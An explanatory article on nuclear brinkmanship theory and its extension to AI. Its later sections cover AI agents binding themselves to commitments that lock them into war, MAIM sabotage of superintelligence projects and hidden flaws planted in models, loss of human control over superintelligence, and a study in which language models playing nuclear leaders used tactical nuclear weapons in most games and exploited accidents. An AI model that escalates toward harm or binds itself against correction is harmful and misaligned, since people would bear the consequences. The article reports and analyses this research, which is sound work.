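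Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied perception in foreign policy, accepted that nuclear crises carry a shared risk of disaster but emphasised how badly leaders read one another. Leaders tend to see an opponent as more united and disciplined than it is, while expecting the opponent to allow for confusion on their own side. Kennedy and his advisers at first thought the shooting down of the U-2 was a deliberate escalation. An accident that looks deliberate may provoke retaliation when it should have persuaded both sides to step back. Kennedy's advisers also made the opposite mistake, thinking that hard-liners had forced Khrushchev to write his tougher second letter, or even that he had lost power, when the Presidium had approved both letters.

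### Who makes the final choice

Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, argue that the risk comes from the leaders themselves. After a collision, a false alarm or even an accidental nuclear explosion, someone still has to decide whether to answer with nuclear weapons. A perfectly rational leader would refuse, so no one would need to fear the accident. Pauly and McDermott think accidents are frightening because real leaders may respond out of panic, anger or a desire for revenge, and because no one can be sure how a particular leader will react.

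Pauly and McDermott describe three sources of chance. The first is accidents, which leaders can make more likely by putting forces on alert or letting pilots fly close to the enemy. Second, a leader may lose self-control or act on a false warning. Third, a leader may lose control of others, for example by giving officers advance authority to fire. The decision leaves the leader's control only in this last case, and even then another person makes it. Pauly and McDermott also redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips may land hurt on a lower ledge, where she must choose whether to climb back up.

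This improves on Schelling's account of how an accident becomes a war, but it makes the theory harder to test, because analysts can attribute almost any outcome to a leader's temperament afterwards. It also gives less reason to expect that a government can finely adjust the danger, since nobody can set the probability that an opponent will lose his temper.

Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) debated the article in a published roundtable. Hymans pointed out that Trachtenberg had made a related argument about July 1914, the standard example of a war nobody wanted. Trachtenberg argued that Germany's Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to control events rather than losing control of them. If he is right, the main historical precedent for inadvertent war is weaker than Schelling's readers assumed. Joshua Rovner went further, suggesting that threats that leave something to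 chance may produce neither bargaining power nor escalation. Pauly and McDermott answered that the net effect was still unclear.

### Counting crises

Statistical studies look for patterns across many crises, but the two best known reach opposite conclusions. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He recorded each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The side with the larger arsenal achieved its aims about half the time, and the other side about one time in six. Kroenig argues that a state with more weapons can accept a higher risk of nuclear war in a contest of brinkmanship because it expects to suffer less if war comes.

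In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied just over 200 demands that states backed with military threats between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded about a fifth of the time, while states without nuclear weapons did so about a third of the time. After allowing for differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage. In their 2017 book, they called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence".

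Both results can be true because they answer different questions. Kroenig counted a state as successful if it achieved its aims in a crisis, including when it was defending what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at compellence, which Schelling considered harder than deterrence. Kroenig's sample is also small, and two observations from the same dispute are not independent. Coding a crisis as a win or a loss hides bargains such as the one over the missiles in Turkey.

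Neither study directly tests the threat that leaves something to chance. A direct test would have to measure how much uncontrolled risk each government created and whether its opponent conceded more as that risk rose. The size of an arsenal is a poor measure of this risk. In 1962 the United States could have delivered about 3,500 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union at most 350. McNamara still insisted that the imbalance made no difference, since no president would accept the loss of even one city, but Trachtenberg concluded that the balance did matter.

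### Experiments with an automated threat

Schelling's roulette box would have taken the decision away from its owner. The Soviet Union later built a slightly similar system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and the system could not reach the leadership, authority to launch passed to an officer in a protected bunker. Unlike with Schelling's box, a human still made the choice, and the system was meant to ensure retaliation, not to extract concessions.

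Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested how people in Britain would respond if a government let a computer decide whether to carry out a nuclear threat. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read a vague warning from President Putin that NATO must not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read one version of a threat to answer any such attack with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries. Putin kept control of the launch in some versions, while in others an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the attack.

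The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. After the vague warning, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit threat, whether automated or controlled by Putin, 56% did, and support for attacking the Russian forces fell from 54% to 45%. On average, participants thought that nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat than under the one Putin controlled. The automated threat also left more of them strongly opposed to defying Russia, 20% compared with 11%.

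In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, but removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its extra effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

They then surveyed 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% when Putin controlled the launch and 39% when a computer did. Automation barely changed how believable they found the explicit threat, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated version. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

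Schelling's roulette box would start a war with a known probability, whereas the machine in this scenario is supposed to launch every time NATO crosses the line. The machine is mainly a commitment, like a trip wire, and chance enters only if it malfunctions. Participants in the first experiment did think an accidental launch was 13 points more likely with automation, but the MPs saw no significant difference. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy with good reason to suspect a bluff.

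### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. That September he announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions and said that his threat to use every available weapon was not a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz cite reports that US intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The lines did not collapse, and Russian troops made an organised retreat from the city of Kherson in November.

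NATO countries sent no forces to fight in Ukraine and refused to impose a no-fly zone. They also delayed some weapons for months or years and restricted how Ukraine could use others. But Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Western aid. Ukraine eventually received long-range rockets, modern tanks and F-16 fighters. It recaptured Kherson, which Putin had declared part of Russia, and in August 2024 it invaded Russia's Kursk region. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles into Russia. Putin approved a looser doctrine for nuclear use, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile with no nuclear warhead at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers at their bases, and Russia again did not respond with nuclear weapons.

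These threats were only partly brinkmanship. Putin mostly hinted that he might choose to use nuclear weapons, which is the form of threat Schelling considered weakest. Janice Gross Stein noted in the roundtable that the United States answered by explicitly threatening severe conventional retaliation for any use of a tactical nuclear weapon, which was easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Pauly and McDermott allowed that Russia might be bad at leaving things to chance. The fighting itself created a danger closer to what Schelling described, since a stray missile or a clash over the Black Sea could have drawn in NATO regardless of what Putin said.

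It is hard to tell how much Russia's nuclear threats achieved because Western leaders had other reasons for holding back. President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine in December 2021, before the invasion and the threats. Even a purely conventional war with Russia would have been terrible, and Russia's arsenal would have worried NATO even if Putin had never mentioned it. The delays in sending weapons also reflected short stocks, long training times and disagreements among allies. Russia did not openly attack the bases in Poland through which the weapons passed, although NATO made few nuclear threats to protect them.

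## Brinkmanship in arguments about AI commitments and the AI race

Schelling looked for a threat that did not depend on a government's will because governments find it hard to bind themselves. A computer program might be able to bind itself easily. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this ability could lead to disaster. In a commitment race, agents hurry to bind themselves first so that others must adapt to them.

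### The hurry to commit

Kokotajlo calls agents bullies and cowards if they choose their actions purely by the expected consequences. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless a reputation for weakness would harm them more. If two of them play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each therefore wants to commit before it has learned much about the other, even though more thought would produce a better commitment.

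An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so committing "first" need not mean committing earlier in time. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit is worst among agents that can inspect or predict one another's reasoning, because they cannot bluff and others may already be reacting to what they are about to decide.

In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying, but they define it differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

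The disagreement behind such a war could be small. Suppose the two systems have 100 units to divide, A values every unit equally, and B's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it gets. The Nash solution gives A about 67 units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62. If A has bound itself to insist on 67, and B has bound itself to insist on the 38 it would get under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they are only five units apart, but neither can accept a deal.

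An obvious objection is that a clever agent would foresee this, but Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early acts on agents before they are wise enough to resist it. Another objection is that people seldom fight ruinous battles over bargains. He answers that people cannot easily make lifelong commitments, whereas an AI system could just alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine that she could have made the threat binding. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

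A commitment race is not brinkmanship, because neither side creates the danger to frighten the other, and neither can end the danger by giving way once both are committed. It is closer to one of the failures Schelling included in his model of threats, where the victim turns out to have already committed itself.

Kokotajlo's post does not mention Schelling, although throwing out the steering wheel is a commitment of the kind Schelling studied. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, drew on international relations and game theory for its research agenda, Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Writers in this field often discuss credibility and commitment but seldom use the threat that leaves something to chance. That may be because Schelling devised it for people who could not credibly commit to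 a ruinous act. An agent that can rewrite its own code and prove that it has done so has less need of such a threat.

### Answering an unfair offer with a lottery

A softer kind of commitment uses probabilities. The online article *Ultimatum game* describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory. In the game, one player offers a split of $10, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. A responder who accepts anything will receive very little. But if responders refuse everything below what they consider fair, two players who differ by a cent over what is fair will both get nothing.

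Yudkowsky suggested accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and an even split is fair. If the proposer wants to keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, say 83%. The proposer then gets $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split, and the responder gets $3.32. If the proposer wants to keep $9, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

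Under the rule, AI system B would accept system A's demand for 67 units with a probability just under 62/67. The chance of a breakdown would fall from certainty to about 7%.

This is a fractional threat, with odds that the responder sets in advance. If a refusal also costs the proposer something, the chance of refusal can be smaller. A proposer who would keep k, and would lose d in a breakdown, gains nothing by being unfair when the chance of refusal exceeds

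(k − 5)/(k + d).

With k = 6 and d = 0, that is one in six. If a breakdown meant a war with a payoff of −94 for the proposer, a chance just above one in a hundred would be enough. Schelling's minimum for a fractional threat, 1/(1 + X), has the same form.

Because nobody loses control, credibility is again a problem. A responder who has already received an offer of $4 does better by taking it than by drawing lots. The rule works only if the proposer can see that the responder will hold the draw and obey it, so the article assumes that the players know each other's algorithms. According to the article, nobody has derived the solution formally.

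Human responders produce a similar effect without drawing lots, because they differ in temper and a proposer who doesn't know how a particular responder will react faces something very like a lottery. In one set of experiments that the article cites, 79% of responders accepted $4, 45% accepted $3 and 20% accepted $1. A proposer facing a random member of that group could expect $4.74 from offering $4 but only $1.80 from offering $1. People punish low offers more heavily than Yudkowsky's rule requires.

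The race continues under this rule, because an agent must adopt it before committing itself to something cruder. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an agent could escape another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

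### Sabotage as a deterrent

States racing to build AI cannot read each other's code, and the argument about them is much closer to Cold War strategy. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage attempts to build superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

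A state that built superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that because either outcome endangers the state's rivals, they would probably sabotage the project or threaten to. The possible measures escalate from espionage to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, including attacks on nearby power plants. The most extreme are physical attacks on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

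The proposal involves two shared dangers. Sabotage may escalate to war between nuclear powers, and an unfinished or badly made superintelligence may escape human control. The saboteur raises the danger of war and can lower it by stopping, while the racing state raises the danger of losing control and can lower it by slowing down. Only the danger of war serves as pressure, as in brinkmanship. The racing state isn't trying to frighten anyone with the danger of losing control of its AI, although that danger gives its rivals a reason to intervene.

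The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two threats differ in credibility. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would not bring back the cities already lost, whereas sabotaging an AI project might prevent the outcome the saboteur fears, so carrying out the threat could make sense at the time. More severe attacks are harder to threaten credibly, which is the problem Schelling addressed, because a missile strike on American soil could start the war both sides want to avoid.

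*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the debate with the United States as the racer and China as the saboteur. MAIM works as a prediction if China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, China acts on that expectation, and the United States backs down. Delaney guesses that these steps have probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it. Although each step is more likely than not, together they imply only about a 25% chance that such pressure would delay AI development by at least six months.

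#### Red lines and visibility

Critics object that AI progress has no obvious point at which to intervene. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but a country can add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. The moment when AI begins to automate AI research is a possible red line, but it is hard to pinpoint.

Delaney replies that ambiguity can deter, as when Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. Delaney also argues that a saboteur can show its limits by starting with small attacks. Both replies resemble Schelling's curved slope, where nobody needs to mark the edge, but climbers on that slope can feel it getting steeper. A government that mistakes a cyberattack for ordinary spying, or does not notice it, gets no such warning.

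The saboteur may also fail to see what its rival is doing. Delaney writes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so a sudden advance could surprise them. But he expects Chinese spies to follow American projects fairly well, and thinks a transition lasting months or years would leave time to react. Even so, predicting how an unprecedented technology would change the balance of power is harder than stealing a laboratory's plans.

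#### Delay and the temptation to strike early

Sabotage may only delay the racing state, which could move its computers underground or spread training across many sites. Delaney replies that AI computing is now highly concentrated and that hardening it would take time and money. An attacker might also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving its owner afraid to use it for military purposes.

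*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that making AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage would create another problem, because MAIM would then depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that expected its rival's data centres to be out of reach in two years would have a reason to attack them now. MAIM therefore remains stable only if AI projects stay fairly easy to sabotage covertly. Delaney lists deliberately forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit MAIM's supporters, but weak security also makes the models easier to steal.

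*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a project endangered their survival, so the aim should be to make such threats less dangerous. The stabilising measures in the original proposal include clear escalation procedures, more openness about AI infrastructure and building data centres far from cities.

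That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks governments can decline to adopt MAIM, but it does not settle whether the threat would succeed. Companies are already building more capable systems, so a demand that they stop is compellence, which is harder than deterrence. The demand would be easier to accept if the saboteur slowed its own work too. Delaney expects China to be willing to slow down if it were worried enough to attack, whereas sabotaging American projects while racing ahead would probably provoke escalation.

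### Why shared ruin may not restrain a race

MAIM adds a threat of sabotage to a race that already carries a danger of ruin. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that the severity of that danger is not enough by itself to stop the race. In the model, which Tan revised in May 2026, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability c, in which case the winner gains its value V and the loser gets nothing. Otherwise each state loses D.

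Deploying first is worth cV − (1 − c)D − I on average. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − c)D. The cost of ruin appears in both and cancels out, so going first is better whenever

V > I/c.

Deployment is worthwhile in itself, however, only when

V > [I + (1 − c)D]/c.

With c = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100 (illustrative numbers, not Tan's), a state will deploy first for any prize above 20, even though it expects an overall loss on any prize below 120. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020 and the lower limit stays at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

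In Tan's comparison with nuclear war, c is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. A state that does not strike survives, with a payoff of zero. Only striking risks ruin, so with the same numbers the prize would have to exceed 120 to justify a strike, or 1,020 if D were 1,000. An AI racer has no such safe alternative if it believes its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway.

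That belief carries most of the argument. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability q if this state held back, and that otherwise nothing would happen. Going first is then better only if

cV − I > (1 − q)(1 − c)D.

For a prize of 60 and D = 100, a state should deploy if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy too. With D = 1,000, it should deploy only if it thinks that likelihood is above 96%. A larger catastrophe therefore encourages restraint unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy.

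This also explains most of Tan's disagreement with the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found in 2025 that states could sustain cooperation if the harm from a disaster exceeded the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they studied the choice before a race begins, whereas his model assumes that the rival accelerates. Reliable monitoring could undermine that assumption, and Tan accepts that it would calm the early stages of a race. Near the end, however, a lagging state might learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, and speed up at the last minute.

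A state's confidence in its own safety work makes the race worse. If a state thinks its system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, going first brings an extra benefit of 10 when D = 100, because it reduces the risk of ruin. This offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the state would go first even for a prize worth almost nothing. The same term would make a state less willing to go first if it thought its rival was more careful, but this case gets little attention in the model.

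#### If the loser keeps something

In the basic case, Tan assumes that the winner takes everything. If the loser instead receives a share S of the value of a safe system, the lower limit becomes I/[(1 − 2S)c]. A 25% share raises the limit from 20 to 40, but deployment still brings an expected loss on any prize below 160. In this example, the suicide region disappears only when the loser's share reaches about 45%. When D is 1,000, the share must be nearly half.

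So relaxing the assumption a little does not restore deterrence, but there are good reasons to doubt that the loser would lose everything. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and that dozens of warheads might survive for retaliation. A close follower might catch up or steal the leading model. A winner might also do better by trading with its rival than by crushing it.

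Tan proposes a treaty to share the gains. The winner would have to keep its promise after becoming strong enough to break it, which is a commitment problem at least as hard as the one Schelling began with. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. He mentions the possibility of building into American AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments.

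Tan's other proposal relies on a penalty that does not cancel out because it falls only on the state that deploys. A developer would deposit money and lose it by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. Sabotage could have a similar effect by penalizing the state that pursues a dangerous project, though Tan's equations do not include it.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

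These arguments assume that the players calculate well. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, examined how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions described in words, which ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

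Payne gave any action at or above the level of nuclear signalling a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. The side responsible knew the escalation was unintended, but its opponent saw only the result. If each action had a 10% chance of an accident, ten actions would carry a 65% chance of at least one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

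A model's action resulted in all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war. Models also tried to take advantage of accidents. After one of its own, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

Nuclear threats seldom made opponents de-escalate. They did so after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved at least tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal, and the mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions.

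At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), which argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats, describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games, not decisions.

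The rules help explain why the models kept escalating. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A one-sided nuclear attack could therefore win, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. In one scenario, the players' instructions included the claim that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In Schelling's altered game of chess, by contrast, disaster is worse for both players than losing.

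Payne also does not compare the 25% figure with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions, so it cannot show whether nuclear threats made retreat more or less likely. A simulation could test brinkmanship directly, which the historical studies do not, but only if disaster were the worst result for everyone and the experimenter varied its odds. Even then, the results would be about language models responding to a written story rather than leaders who expect to die if they are wrong.

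Such games can show how a particular model's behaviour changes with its instructions. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and never went beyond limited nuclear use in them. In games with deadlines, it won six out of eight and crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use every time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. But anyone who had tested the model only in the open-ended games would have judged it far more restrained than it proved to be.
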